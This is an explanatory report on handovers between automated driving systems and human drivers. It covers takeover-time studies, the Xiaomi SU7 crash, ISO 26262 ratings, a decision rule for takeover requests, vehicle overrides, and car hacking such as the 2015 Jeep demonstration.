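In a planned handover, such as one before a motorway exit, drivers can choose when to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, tested 26 drivers in this situation while they either read a newspaper or monitored the system. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017), the drivers were between 20 and 52 years old, and the simulated car was travelling at 70 miles an hour.

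The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. In that time the car would travel 59 to 804 metres. Drivers who were reading took longer, and their times varied more. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues report a median delay 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than in studies that put drivers under time pressure, depending on what the driver was doing.

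A slow takeover in this experiment is not a failure, because nobody had asked the drivers to hurry. Someone who took 20 seconds may have finished a paragraph, folded the newspaper and checked the mirrors, as a designer would want. A manufacturer that measures takeover times only in emergencies will therefore underestimate how early to issue a routine request.

### What 129 studies found

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies, with 4,556 participants in total, that reported 520 mean takeover times under different conditions. These means averaged 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown.

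The average of 2.72 seconds mixes people braking for a sudden obstacle with people who had a minute to take over, so it is a poor guide to any particular handover. Comparisons within the same experiment are more useful, because everything else stays the same. The table shows the average differences that Zhang and colleagues found.

| Condition | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget rather than a short one | +1.35 s |
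| Holding a device, such as a phone or tablet | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed rather than alert* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Visual task without holding anything | +0.29 s |
| Request that the driver could anticipate* | −0.54 s |
| Takeover request rather than none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover rather than the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration rather than a light alone* | −1.41 s |

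\* Based on five or fewer studies.

Drivers take much longer to take over when they are holding something, and this is one of the easier delays to prevent. Zhang and colleagues recommend against using handheld devices when an urgent takeover is possible. Watching a film on a screen fixed to the dashboard leaves the driver's hands free, and the car can stop the film when it requests a takeover.

Adding up the figures in the table would be misleading, because they come from different experiments. Zhang and colleagues therefore also fitted a statistical model to all 520 means. It predicts the natural logarithm of the takeover time:

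ln(takeover time) = constant + effect of holding a device + effect of traffic + effect of urgency + …

The model adds effects on a logarithmic scale, so each effect multiplies the time in seconds. For an urgent request with a sound, on an empty road, to someone looking at a fixed screen, the model predicts a mean of 2.15 seconds. Holding a device multiplies this by 1.26, and having to consider other traffic multiplies it by 1.20. Someone holding a tablet on a busy motorway would therefore take 3.25 seconds on average (2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20). If the situation is not urgent, this is multiplied by a further 1.59, giving 5.2 seconds.

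Drivers also take longer to take over in denser traffic, according to the experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate. Younger drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on a quiet road, 3.32 in medium traffic and 3.52 in dense traffic. Traffic gives the driver more to look at and leaves fewer safe ways to avoid an obstacle.

Drivers who receive no takeover request take 0.58 seconds longer on average to take over. This average understates the risk of silent failures because it excludes drivers who never reacted and so have no takeover time. Victor and colleagues' experiments showed that people may not act in time even when they are watching the road, which is the main danger of a silent failure.

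### The slow tail

Takeover times have a right-skewed distribution, meaning that most are fairly close together but a few are much longer. If designers set the time budget at the average, a large share of drivers will have too little time, so Eriksson and Stanton urge manufacturers to design for the whole range of drivers.

One experiment in the table compiled by Liang and colleagues involved older people who were reading when the request came. They took an average of 4.33 seconds to start driving, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.84 seconds. The shares below are the proportions of people who would not have started driving when the time budget ran out, if their times followed a log-normal curve, a common right-skewed shape. They are calculated from the curve, and nobody has measured them directly.

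| Time budget | Share who have not yet started to drive | Late drivers per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 4.33 s (the average) | 42% | 420,000 |
| 7 s | 8% | 80,000 |
| 10 s | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| 15 s | 0.06% | 600 |

According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, earlier reviewers considered less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver and 10 seconds adequate. The 10-second figure also appears in regulations. In this example, 10 seconds is enough for nearly everyone, but it still leaves 12,000 late drivers per million requests, and those who start in the ninth second have almost no time to act.

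The slowest drivers probably take longer than the curve suggests, because some will have fallen asleep or become ill. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes may come from extremely rare delays, beyond the slowest 0.001% of responses, and that their analysis cannot establish a safe time budget. Their finding on closed eyes is also a poor guide to how sleeping drivers respond, because someone who has shut their eyes for an experiment can open them at once, while a person who wakes from deep sleep may be confused for minutes.

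Giving drivers more time cannot solve this, because some will not respond however long the car waits. Riender Happee, who led a European research project on handovers, said in Robohub's *Split-second decisions* (2017) that his team was close to concluding that the technology must always be ready to resolve the situation if the driver does not take back control.

Liang and colleagues conclude that takeovers improve as the time budget grows beyond what a driver needs, but get worse again if it is unnecessarily long. A driver who gets a request long before any visible problem may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore propose adaptive budgets, in which the car would predict how long this driver needs in this situation and add a buffer. A driver watching the road would get a later request than one holding a tablet.

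The proposal suits planned handovers, where the ADS can choose when to issue the request. After a sudden failure, there may not be enough time for a slow driver, but the car can gain some by slowing down. A car doing 110 kilometres an hour reaches an obstacle 200 metres ahead in 6.5 seconds. If it starts to brake gently at 2 m/s² as it issues the request, the driver has 9.5 seconds, and the car reaches the obstacle at 42 kilometres an hour.

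### Real roads and missing drivers

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulators. Only 5 of the 129 studies in Zhang's analysis used a real car. People in a simulator know they can't get hurt, which may make them respond more slowly than they would on a road. They also know they are in an experiment about automated driving and probably expect something to happen, which may make them respond faster.

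Practice may also bias the published averages considerably. People responded one second faster on their second takeover than on their first, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions, so many of the averages include practised responses. An owner whose car issues an emergency request once in three years will respond more like someone taking over for the first time.

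Liang and colleagues report 1,143 takeovers in real vehicles from four manufacturers. The average time was 1.14 seconds, less than half of Zhang's figure, and the averages for individual manufacturers ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. But these cases come from tests of automated cars, in which trained drivers had the job of watching the road. They show how fast a prepared person can react, and a fallback user who is watching a film is not prepared in that way.

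Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age on average takeover times, even in experiments that compared people of about 20 with people of about 70. In Liang and colleagues' table, older people who were reading took 0.7 seconds longer than younger ones in one experiment, while age made no significant difference in another. Older drivers may compensate by taking over promptly even when they do not have to, or by getting less absorbed in other activities. However, researchers have tested few people over 80, and those who volunteer for simulator studies may be fitter than others of their age.

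More important gaps are drowsiness and the length of the automated drive, which Zhang and colleagues could not analyse because many studies did not record them. Gold's participants had been in the automated car for about 15 minutes. A person who has spent three hours on a motorway at night with nothing to do is more likely to be asleep, and a motorway ADS would be most attractive for such journeys.

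### The Xiaomi SU7 crash

A crash in China shows why a fast takeover may not be enough. On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on a motorway in Anhui province, and three people in the car died. Roadworks had closed the lane and diverted traffic to the other side of the road. The car was using Navigate on Autopilot, a Level 2 system. Xiaomi published a timeline from the car's data:

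| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | The driver-assistance system is on, at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | The system issues a mild distraction warning |
| 22:36:48 | It warns the driver to hold the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | It warns of an obstacle and begins to slow the car |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes control, steers left and presses the brake pedal 31% of the way |
| 22:44:26 | The driver presses the pedal 38% of the way |
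| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier; its last confirmed speed is 97 km/h |

The driver took over about one second after the warning, which was faster than the average in most of the simulator experiments and excellent by the usual measure. But the crash came only two to four seconds after the warning, so the driver had one to three seconds to understand the diversion and get the car through it.

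Even prompt, hard braking might not have prevented the crash. From 116 kilometres an hour, a car braking at 8 m/s² needs about 65 metres to stop, plus 32 metres for a one-second reaction, or about 97 metres in total. At roughly that speed, a car covers 60 to 120 metres in two to four seconds. The timeline lists times only in whole seconds, which is too coarse to settle whether 97 metres were available. It is also the manufacturer's own account of a crash involving its system.

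The system's late recognition of the barrier limited the driver most. To give ten seconds of warning at 116 kilometres an hour, the system would have had to recognise the barrier from 322 metres away. Zhang and colleagues recommend that engineers concentrate on giving drivers more time, through longer-range sensors or radio messages from other vehicles, rather than on new kinds of alarm. A message from the roadworks could have reached the car kilometres before the barrier.

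The SU7 crash shows how little time a late handover leaves, even for a driver who responds at once. A fallback user reading a book would have had the same few seconds and might have needed most of them just to look up. Because the SU7 had a Level 2 system, the crash does not show how a Level 3 car would have performed.

### Cars that rely on a fallback user

Manufacturers have mostly avoided handovers at such speeds by limiting Level 3 to slow traffic. Honda leased 100 cars with a traffic-jam system in Japan in 2021. Mercedes-Benz introduced Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022 for motorway traffic at up to 60 kilometres an hour and raised the limit to 95 in 2025. In 2024, BMW launched a system that works at up to 60 kilometres an hour. While these systems are driving, the person in the driver's seat may watch a film or answer emails but may not sleep.

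Low speed helps the person take over, and it also shortens the car's stopping distance. At a deceleration of 8 m/s², a car stops in 17 metres from 60 kilometres an hour and in 69 metres from 120. If the fallback user does not respond in a traffic jam, the car can stop in its lane among vehicles that are already moving slowly.

Some manufacturers have since retreated from Level 3. Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class presented in January 2026, after weak demand, and focused on a Level 2 system that also works in cities. Stellantis, which owns Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, announced a system for speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour in February 2025 and had reportedly shelved it by August. A Level 2 system that works almost everywhere may be easier to sell, even though the driver has to keep watching the road, because a feature that works only in motorway jams gives the driver little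 relief for its price.

Other companies and governments are moving ahead with automation that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. In December 2025 China's industry ministry approved its first two Level 3 models for trials on designated roads. One may drive itself in traffic jams at up to 50 kilometres an hour in Chongqing, and the other may drive itself at up to 80 in Beijing. General Motors plans to offer eyes-off driving on motorways from 2028, starting with an electric Cadillac. To give a driver ten seconds' warning of a blocked lane, a car must recognise it from 167 metres away at 60 kilometres an hour and from 306 metres at 110.

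## Choosing which failures go to a person and which the vehicle handles

A longer warning helps only with failures that a person can do something about, so designers have to sort the failures before they can set a time budget. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, compiled a list of reasons why a privately owned automated car might have to stop itself. It has 27 entries in three groups:

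- Seventeen are driving failures within the operational design domain. The car may lose some of its ability to drive after a crash, a hardware fault, a software error, a power failure or violent interference by an occupant. It may lose its radio link, or the traffic management system may fail or come under attack. The conditions around it may also change, for example through flash ice, fog banks, flooding, objects in the road, roadworks or traffic jams.
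- Four concern the limits of the domain. The driver may not have taken over by the time the car reaches the limit, the sensors may no longer give reliable information, signs or markings may be wrong, or the car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule.
- Six are things the designers did not expect or allow for. They range from a known hazard that turns out stronger than planned to situations nobody imagined, and include incorrect behaviour by the occupants.

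Kröger and Brettin drew their list from outside sources and their own experience, and do not claim it is complete. The groups are based on why a car stops, not on who should respond. Flash ice and traffic jams are in the same group, although a car can slide within a second on ice and can wait in a jam for an hour.

To choose a responder, a designer needs to know how much time there is, what still works, and whether a person would have information the ADS lacks. The table sorts some of the reasons by these criteria for a car on a motorway, using rough estimates of the times.

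| Reason for stopping | Time available | What still works | What a person could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known limit of the domain ahead | A minute or more | Everything | The ability to drive beyond the limit |
| Lost radio link | Minutes, if the ADS can drive without it | All driving functions | The ability to continue the journey |
| Roadworks or wrong signs | Seconds to minutes | Sensors, brakes and steering | An understanding of what the signs and cones mean |
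| Fog bank | Seconds | Brakes, steering and some sensors | Little, because fog also affects eyesight |
| Sensor fault | Seconds or less | The other sensors | An independent view of the road |
| Flash ice | About a second | Everything, but with little grip | Little that stability control does not do faster |
| Failure of the power supply or main computer | Less than a second | Only parts with their own backup | Nothing quickly enough |

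People are most useful when every part works but the ADS cannot interpret the scene, provided it detects the problem early enough to request help. They are much less useful when a mechanical part has failed, since a person who presses the brake pedal depends on the same brakes as the ADS.

Designers cannot decide in advance whether a person or the vehicle should handle each unexpected problem, because they do not know what those problems will be. They can still plan a response based on which abilities the car has lost. A car that can no longer detect obstacles ahead has to slow down whether the cause is a broken radar, a swarm of insects or something nobody has thought of.

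Kröger and Brettin also worked through what would follow from five of the reasons, in two brainstorming sessions with up to eight knowledgeable participants. In most cases the car could start a stop and complete it safely, but in some it would have kept driving in violation of traffic rules or outside its design limits. These results are expert judgements rather than tests of real cars, but they suggest that designers cannot assume the automatic stop will always begin.

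### How engineers rate a driver's ability to cope

Engineers already judge whether people can cope with a failure when they apply ISO 26262. They rate each hazard on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how likely the car is to be in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Fast driving on a divided highway gets E4 because it takes up more than a tenth of driving time.
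- Controllability runs from C0, for hazards that people can generally control, to C3, for hazards that are difficult or impossible to control.

Together, the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how rigorously the manufacturer must develop the parts involved. If none of the ratings is zero, engineers can add the three numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management.

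Suppose a fault could kill someone (S3) on a motorway (E4). If nearly every driver could prevent the crash (C1), the three numbers add up to 8 and the fault gets ASIL B. If the driver probably could not (C3), they add up to 10 and it gets ASIL D. The manufacturer can therefore use less rigorous methods when it can rely on the driver to prevent a crash.

NHTSA assessed how this works for lane centring, the function that keeps a car in the middle of its lane. An unexpected loss of lane centring is rated ASIL B if the driver is attentive, and ASIL D if a Level 2 driver has stopped paying attention or the car operates at Levels 3 to 5. NHTSA found no clear guidance in the standard on rating controllability for automated vehicles, so it assumed the worst rating, C3, for Levels 4 and 5. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) expects C3 to apply generally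 from Level 3 upwards, because the occupant may be unable to drive at all.

An attentive driver does not help with every fault. If lane centring steers the car out of its lane, NHTSA rates the hazard ASIL D at every level of automation, assuming no limit on how hard the system can steer. A car that loses steering assistance on a straight road stays roughly on course for a moment, but one that steers hard towards the next lane may leave no time for anyone to react.

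*Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* (Monkhouse, 2022) traces the idea of controllability in cars to European research projects of the early 1990s. The idea suits ordinary cars well. For example, engineers may require that a car's acceleration never exceed what the driver has demanded by more than 1.5 m/s² for longer than one second. If the engine exceeds this limit, the software limits its power. In the meantime, the driver feels the car surge and brakes or lifts off the accelerator.

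This approach relies on a driver who is in control and responsible, knows what is happening around the car, and can cope if a faulty function switches off. Engineers rarely had to state these assumptions, but none of them holds for a fallback user who is reading when the radar fails.

In *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety*, Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid (2020) tried to adapt the idea to shared driving. For each driving task, such as steering or following another vehicle, they ask who performs it, who monitors it, and who could recognise a developing danger and act. With adaptive cruise control, the driver has to help with monitoring, partly because a driver may notice another car about to cut in before the system does.

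They also applied the questions to a traffic-jam system that they class as Level 3. For the basic control tasks the system affects, the car drives and monitors, but the car and the driver share responsibility for safety. They expect this driver to stay vigilant, which SAE International does not require of a Level 3 fallback user. A user who is watching a film cannot share that responsibility until the takeover is complete.

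Monkhouse and colleagues acknowledge that their model still needs a method for applying it and a time element. Without the time element, it cannot distinguish a takeover with a minute's warning from one with two seconds' warning.

Manufacturers often build automated cars from existing models, whose steering and brakes they designed with a driver as the backup. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) points out that when controllability is rated C3, these older parts have to meet stricter requirements than their original ones, which raises costs. The ADS also needs enough redundancy that no single fault can keep it from reaching a minimal risk condition.

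### A rule for takeover requests

A designer can compare a takeover request with an automatic response by estimating the harm to expect from each. Let p be the chance that the person takes over in time. L1 is the expected harm if they do, L2 is the expected harm if they do not, and L3 is the expected harm if the vehicle handles the failure itself. The car should request a takeover if

p × L1 + (1 − p) × L2 < L3

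L1 is above zero because someone who takes over in time may still crash. Suppose, for illustration, that L1 is 1, L2 is 100 and L3 is 5 on a common scale, such as expected injuries per 100,000 failures. If 90% of takeovers succeed, requesting one causes an expected harm of 10.9 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100), more than twice the harm of an automatic stop.

Rearranging the rule gives the success rate at which the request becomes the better choice:

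p > (L2 − L3) / (L2 − L1)

With these harms, p must exceed 95/99, or about 96%. ISO 26262 sets a lower threshold for "normally controllable" hazards (C2). Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* quotes the standard as requiring that at least 90% of drivers or other road users can usually avoid harm. A failure could therefore count as normally controllable and still be one that the vehicle should handle itself.

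In the earlier takeover example, about 92% of the older people who were reading would have started to drive within 7 seconds, and 98.8% within 10. If starting to drive counted as success, a 7-second budget would miss the 96% bar and a 10-second budget would meet it.

A safer automatic stop raises the bar, as the table shows. L1 and L2 stay at 1 and 100.

| Expected harm if the vehicle handles it (L3) | Share of takeovers that must succeed |
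|---|---|
| 20 | More than 80.8% |
| 10 | More than 90.9% |
| 5 | More than 96.0% |
| 2 | More than 99.0% |
| 1 or less | No success rate is high enough |

If better sensors and brakes reduce L3 from 5 to 2, the 10-second budget in the example narrowly fails. Once the automatic stop is as safe as a successful takeover, the designer has no safety reason to request a takeover, however good the driver is.

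L3 also depends on where the car is, since stopping on an empty shoulder is much safer than stopping in a fast lane. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how well a driverless vehicle can transfer control to its own backup before a fault becomes dangerous. The scale runs from T0, a seamless switch to a full backup, to T3, no usable backup. Half of the paper's authors work for Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company owned by Daimler Truck.

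Shinde and colleagues rate both what the vehicle is designed to achieve and what tests show it can achieve in given conditions. A car with spare brakes and a spare computer might be designed for T0 but manage only T2 beside a blocked shoulder, where it has to stop in its lane. If the gap is two classes or more, they would reject the manufacturer's claim for those conditions unless the manufacturer changes the design or the operational design domain. The scale is only a proposal, and they leave open what success rate each class requires. But it would prevent a manufacturer from justifying stops in a tunnel by citing how little harm a stop on an empty shoulder does.

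The value of 100 for a failed takeover applies when the car can no longer protect itself after the person fails to respond, but many cars still can. If the car can make a safe stop after waiting, L2 might be only 6, slightly worse than stopping at once. The minimum chance of a successful takeover needed to justify a request then falls to 20% ((6 − 5) / (6 − 1)), so a request makes sense even if most people miss it. A good automatic stop therefore makes requests both less necessary and less dangerous, as long as waiting leaves the car enough time and distance to stop.

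*Human versus automation in responding to failures* applies this kind of reasoning, using expected values to decide whether a person or a machine should detect a failure. The calculation also includes the probability of a failure and the consequences of misses and false alarms.

The rule is hard to apply because p is hard to estimate. Manufacturers can estimate L3 from fault injection and simulated stops, but most estimates of p come from simulators, and emergency takeovers by ordinary owners are too rare to measure well. When L3 is small compared with L2, a difference of a few percentage points in p can reverse the answer. If the plausible values of p lie on both sides of the threshold, it is safer to improve the automatic response than to rely on the favourable estimate.

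### Four failures at 120 kilometres an hour

A car travelling at 120 kilometres an hour (33.3 metres a second) stops in 8.3 seconds and 139 metres if it brakes at a steady 4 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. If it first waits ten seconds for a person to respond, it travels 333 metres before it starts to brake and 472 metres in total.

Suppose first that the car is working normally and its operational design domain ends 2 kilometres ahead, 60 seconds away. The ADS can request a takeover at once and keep driving. If nobody responds, it can wait until 56 seconds after the request to brake and still stop before the domain ends. In practice, it should start earlier and look for a shoulder or lay-by. The person has time to take over and to steady their steering, which took up to 40 seconds in the Leeds simulator. This task can go to a person because the car can stop itself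 throughout, so the request has little downside.

Losing one of two brake circuits is different, because a person who takes over has to brake with the same remaining circuit. Suppose the car can now brake at 4 m/s² instead of 8. Its shortest stopping distance from 120 kilometres an hour doubles from 69 to 139 metres. Slowing to 85 kilometres an hour brings the distance back to about 69 metres, and the ADS can start slowing immediately.

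The ADS then has to decide how far to drive without a spare circuit. If the remaining one fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance of its failing during a ten-minute drive to the next exit is about one in 600,000. Driving to the exit may well be safer than stopping beside fast traffic, unless the same leak or electrical fault is affecting both circuits. Kröger and Brettin found that European rules do not specify how to handle such partial failures. A person may later drive the car to a garage, but the car does not need an urgent takeover.

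If a main sensor fails, as in the car with the dead radar, a person can help because their eyes work independently of the radar. But as the ADS issues the request, it should slow the car enough to stop within the distance at which the remaining sensors can reliably detect a stationary object. If nobody responds, it should pull over. Suppose that distance is 100 metres and the car takes half a second to start braking, then slows at 4 m/s². It can stop in time only if it is travelling at 95 kilometres an hour or less. If fog cuts the distance to 50 metres, the limit is 65 kilometres an hour.

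A car that has lost all its forward sensors has only a stored picture of the road ahead, which becomes less reliable the longer the car drives. The car should brake at once, because if it waited ten seconds at 120 km/h, it would travel 333 metres without any view of the traffic ahead.

The loss of the main computer leaves even less time. If there is no backup computer, nobody is driving until the person takes the wheel. Even if the person responds quickly and does so in three seconds, the car has already travelled 100 metres. On a gentle bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, a car that goes straight for that distance ends up 5 metres to the side, more than the width of a lane.

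A spare computer that takes over within a tenth of a second limits the sideways error to less than a centimetre. It can then stop the car in about 8 seconds, before a person given ten seconds to take over would have run out of time. The spare needs its own power supply and its own connections to the brakes and steering, or a single fault could disable both computers.

The table applies the same reasoning to a wider set of failures in a Level 3 car on a motorway.

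| Failure or event | First responder | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Known limit of the domain ahead | Fallback user, after an early request | Vehicle stops before the limit |
| Roadworks that the ADS recognises early but cannot interpret | Fallback user, while the vehicle slows | Vehicle stops before the roadworks |
| Loss of one redundant brake circuit | Vehicle slows and drives to a safe place | Fallback user, without urgency |
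| Loss of a main sensor | Vehicle slows to suit the other sensors and requests a takeover | Vehicle pulls over if nobody responds |
| Sudden fog or heavy rain | Vehicle slows to suit what its sensors can detect | Fallback user, or an automatic stop |
| Loss of all forward sensors | Vehicle brakes at once | Fallback user, if they respond during the stop |
| Loss of the main computer | Spare computer stops the vehicle | A separate braking function |
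| No response to a takeover request | Vehicle stops | Help from outside the vehicle |

A robotaxi has no fallback user, so the vehicle has to respond first to every failure in the table, and a remote operator can help only after the vehicle has reached a safe speed or stopped. The table also assumes that the vehicle has identified the failure correctly. If the ADS cannot tell whether it has lost one sensor or all of them, it should respond as if it had lost them all, because braking unnecessarily for a few seconds is usually less dangerous than driving without sensors. A suspected attack needs separate treatment because a hacker may have tampered with the parts that the table's responses depend on.

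### Taking control without a request

A fallback user may take control unasked after noticing something the ADS has missed, such as the construction lights that the Waymo passenger saw. The ADS will not request a takeover in that situation, so the person's intervention is the last protection left. A Level 3 car should therefore let a capable person override it. NHTSA lists failure to disengage when the driver wants the system to as a lane-centring hazard, and rates it ASIL D at Level 3.

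But a person can also take control by mistake, for example by knocking the wheel while reaching for a bag or panicking at a manoeuvre that the ADS was handling well. Monkhouse and colleagues warn that a person might take control too early because they perceive a problem. Kröger and Brettin give high priority to ensuring that accidental contact with the controls doesn't switch off the automation.

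Designers can separate deliberate from accidental actions by requiring a firm grip, a longer push on the pedal or two actions together. Each check takes time, and at 120 kilometres an hour the car travels 17 metres in half a second. Braking and steering may need different rules. A car can add the person's braking immediately and keep steering itself until it detects hands on the wheel. If every touch of the brake pedal switched the whole ADS off, a person who braked while holding a book would leave the car with neither the person nor the system steering. NHTSA's analysts identified this danger as part of the hazard of a badly coordinated handover.

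NHTSA found that lane-centring systems in existing cars may switch off or pause when the driver steers sharply, brakes or uses the indicator, and that manufacturers have not standardised these responses. A driver who changes cars may therefore expect braking to switch off lane centring when it does not, or the reverse.

One simple safeguard is to limit how hard the system can turn the steering wheel. NHTSA gives the example of 3 newton-metres, about the twist from a 1.7-kilogram weight hanging from the rim of an ordinary steering wheel. The driver can overpower that even if the software is faulty, but a weak system can't steer round tighter bends.

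Not every occupant should have this power. A passenger in a Level 4 car may be drunk, may have just woken up or may be a child. The car can let such passengers request a stop and leave the ADS to choose where, so they can act on a danger they have seen without having to steer.

### When the vehicle overrides the person

Cars already override their drivers in small ways. Monkhouse points out that anti-lock brakes and stability control can replace the driver's braking with their own. They act briefly and for a narrow purpose, and most drivers accept them.

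Researchers at Bosch, a car-parts manufacturer, and their university colleagues tested a much stronger intervention, in which the car takes control from a driver who is about to crash if the car can avoid the accident. *Designing a Guardian Angel* (Maurer, Erbach and colleagues, 2018) proposed this for drivers who make mistakes, fall asleep or cannot see through fog that radar can penetrate.

The researchers put 24 people in a driving simulator, where each drove two routes. On one route, a police car crossed a junction at high speed just as the participant pulled away from the stop line. The participant's car braked and steered slightly left to avoid it. On the other route, the researchers asked participants to take a photograph and write a message on their phones, so that they missed a sign. At the last moment, the car braked hard and turned left to keep them on their route. Half the participants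 heard beeps when the car intervened, and the others heard a spoken explanation.

All but one of the 24 people wanted the safety function in their own car. Opinions on the navigation function were mixed, and people resisted it by steering, braking or accelerating against the car. Spoken explanations were more popular than beeps, especially on the navigation route, where eight of the 12 people who heard only beeps disliked them because they could not tell what the car was doing. Almost everyone wanted a warning before the car took control, but an emergency intervention often leaves no time for one.

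Most participants kept pressing the accelerator throughout the safety intervention. If the car had handed back full control as soon as the danger passed, it could have surged forward. Participants were also unsure when they could drive again, and one asked for permission. A car that overrides its driver should therefore ignore the held pedal until the driver releases it, and then make clear that the driver has control again.

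When Maurer and colleagues asked more abstractly about handing over control, only eight people were willing to do it in critical situations. Ten were undecided and six preferred to drive without automation. Experiencing a successful rescue may have made the idea more attractive, or people may treat a brief intervention differently from giving up control in general.

The study is weak evidence about the wider public. The participants came from Bosch and a university, 20 of them were under 40, and nearly all described themselves as keen on technology. The simulated car also never intervened wrongly. Fourteen participants said they would stop using such a system after an error, so the strong support might fall after a single unnecessary swerve.

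An unnecessary swerve is also the main safety objection, because a system strong enough to steer against a determined driver can steer a safe car into danger, and the driver cannot correct it. This is the lane-centring hazard rated ASIL D at every level of automation. The decision rule applies here too, weighing the harm from wrong interventions against the harm from the driver mistakes the system prevents.

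That comparison favours the vehicle most when a crash is imminent, the driver's action would cause it or fail to prevent it, and the car has a clear way to avoid it. Braking is easier to justify than steering because a car that brakes needlessly stays in its lane, although a following car may still hit it. The comparison favours the vehicle much less when its software has only selected a different route or predicted that it would drive slightly better.

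The vehicle should also have less authority to override the driver when it has a fault. If a person takes over because the radar is reporting objects that are not there, an emergency function that uses the same radar could still brake against the driver's wishes for a lorry that does not exist. Boeing 737 MAX pilots faced this kind of conflict when an automatic system kept acting on a faulty sensor. After a takeover, the car should switch off any override that depends on the suspect part and tell the driver which protections no longer work. Anti-lock braking can stay on because it relies on wheel-speed sensors, not the radar.

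## What to do when the vehicle may have been hacked

If the radar breaks, the cameras usually still work, so the ADS can slow down and rely on them. But a hacker who has broken into the car's computers may have made the cameras, the brakes and the warning screen all unreliable.

*Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) lists cybersecurity problems among the reasons for a backup driver to take over, along with bad weather, roadworks and hardware failures. Unlike bad weather, however, an attack may stop the steering wheel and pedals from working.

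### How an attack differs from a random fault

Redundancy protects a car from random faults because separate parts seldom fail together, but an attacker can interfere with several parts at once. If two of three steering sensors give the same false angle, a voting system discards the correct reading from the third. This happened by accident on the Lufthansa A321 with the frozen sensors.

Random faults tend to look odd, but an attacker can try to send values that look normal, so average detection rates are misleading. Suppose a detector misses only one kind of bad signal, which accounts for 1% of random faults. It will catch 99% of random faults, but none of the attacks by someone who has found the gap.

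Attacks can also affect many cars at once. In the earlier example, a fleet of 4,488 robotaxis had a dangerous fault about once every two days, so a small control room could deal with each fault. But if all the cars share a software flaw, an attacker might affect them all within a minute. The problem can extend beyond one company because competing manufacturers install the same computer chips, as Chip's *Najsłabszy punkt nowoczesnego auta. Nie znajduje się w samochodzie* (2026) points out.

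Finally, an attacker may want the car to hand over control. If 100,000 Level 3 cars issued false takeover requests at once, and their users responded like the older readers in the earlier example, about 1,200 people would still not be driving after ten seconds. The attacker could do this without controlling any car's steering or brakes. A car therefore has to stay safe when its user misses a takeover request, even if nothing is wrong with the car.

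### The Jeep demonstration

In July 2015, Andy Greenberg, a writer for *Wired*, drove a Jeep Cherokee along a highway in St Louis while the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek interfered with the car from miles away. He had volunteered, and Miller had told him not to panic, but he did not know what they would do.

The researchers started with the air vents, the music and the windscreen wipers, and then cut power to the wheels. Greenberg told PBS News Hour that this shocked him. The researchers had not known that the road had no shoulder at that point.

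| What the researchers affected | What the driver could do |
|---|---|
| Air vents, music and wipers | Keep driving, though he could not turn the music down |
| Drive to the wheels, on the highway | Steer while the Jeep slowed, roll to an exit ramp and restart it |
| Brakes, in a later test at low speed | Pump the pedal without effect until the Jeep slid into a ditch |
| Steering, only at low speed in reverse | Avoid reversing |

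*Remotely Hacking a Car While It's Driving* (Schneier, 2015) quotes at length Greenberg's account of being the driver in such a hack. What he could still do depended on which part of the car the researchers reached. When the car lost drive on the highway, he could still steer, and turning the ignition off and on restored the drive. When the researchers disabled the brakes, he could not stop the car even with his foot on the pedal.

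Restarting would not always have helped either. According to Fierce Electronics' *Car Hackers Take Control of Jeep's Steering and Braking*, Miller and Valasek could lock the Jeep's electronic parking brake so that it stayed on after a restart. They did this in 2016, this time working from inside the Jeep. They also made it turn sharply at speed, and could disable the steering so that the wheel was "super-hard" to turn.

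The manufacturer, FCA US, had known of a weakness since a security test in January 2014, according to its own chronology, *RA3/4 Improved Vehicle Security Protection* (2015). It recalled about 1.4 million vehicles on 23 July 2015, two days after Greenberg's article appeared. Its mobile network provider, Sprint, also blocked outside access to the vehicles without owners having to do anything.

NHTSA's *ODI RESUME* (2016), which closed the US regulator's investigation, counts 30 complaints and field reports from owners who suspected hacking or theft by hackers. Of these, 26 came after the article. The regulator confirmed none as hacking, and none described the steering and braking effects that the researchers had demonstrated. The Jeep case is therefore good evidence that a moving car can be attacked, but it gives little indication of how often this happens.

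### Whether the wheel and pedals still work

*Developing a Taxonomy of Elements Adversarial to Autonomous Vehicles* (Saffary, Inampudi and Siegel, 2024) describes the driver as the fail-safe of a Level 3 car. A driver can be a fail-safe against hacking only if the attacker cannot interfere anywhere between the controls and the tyres.

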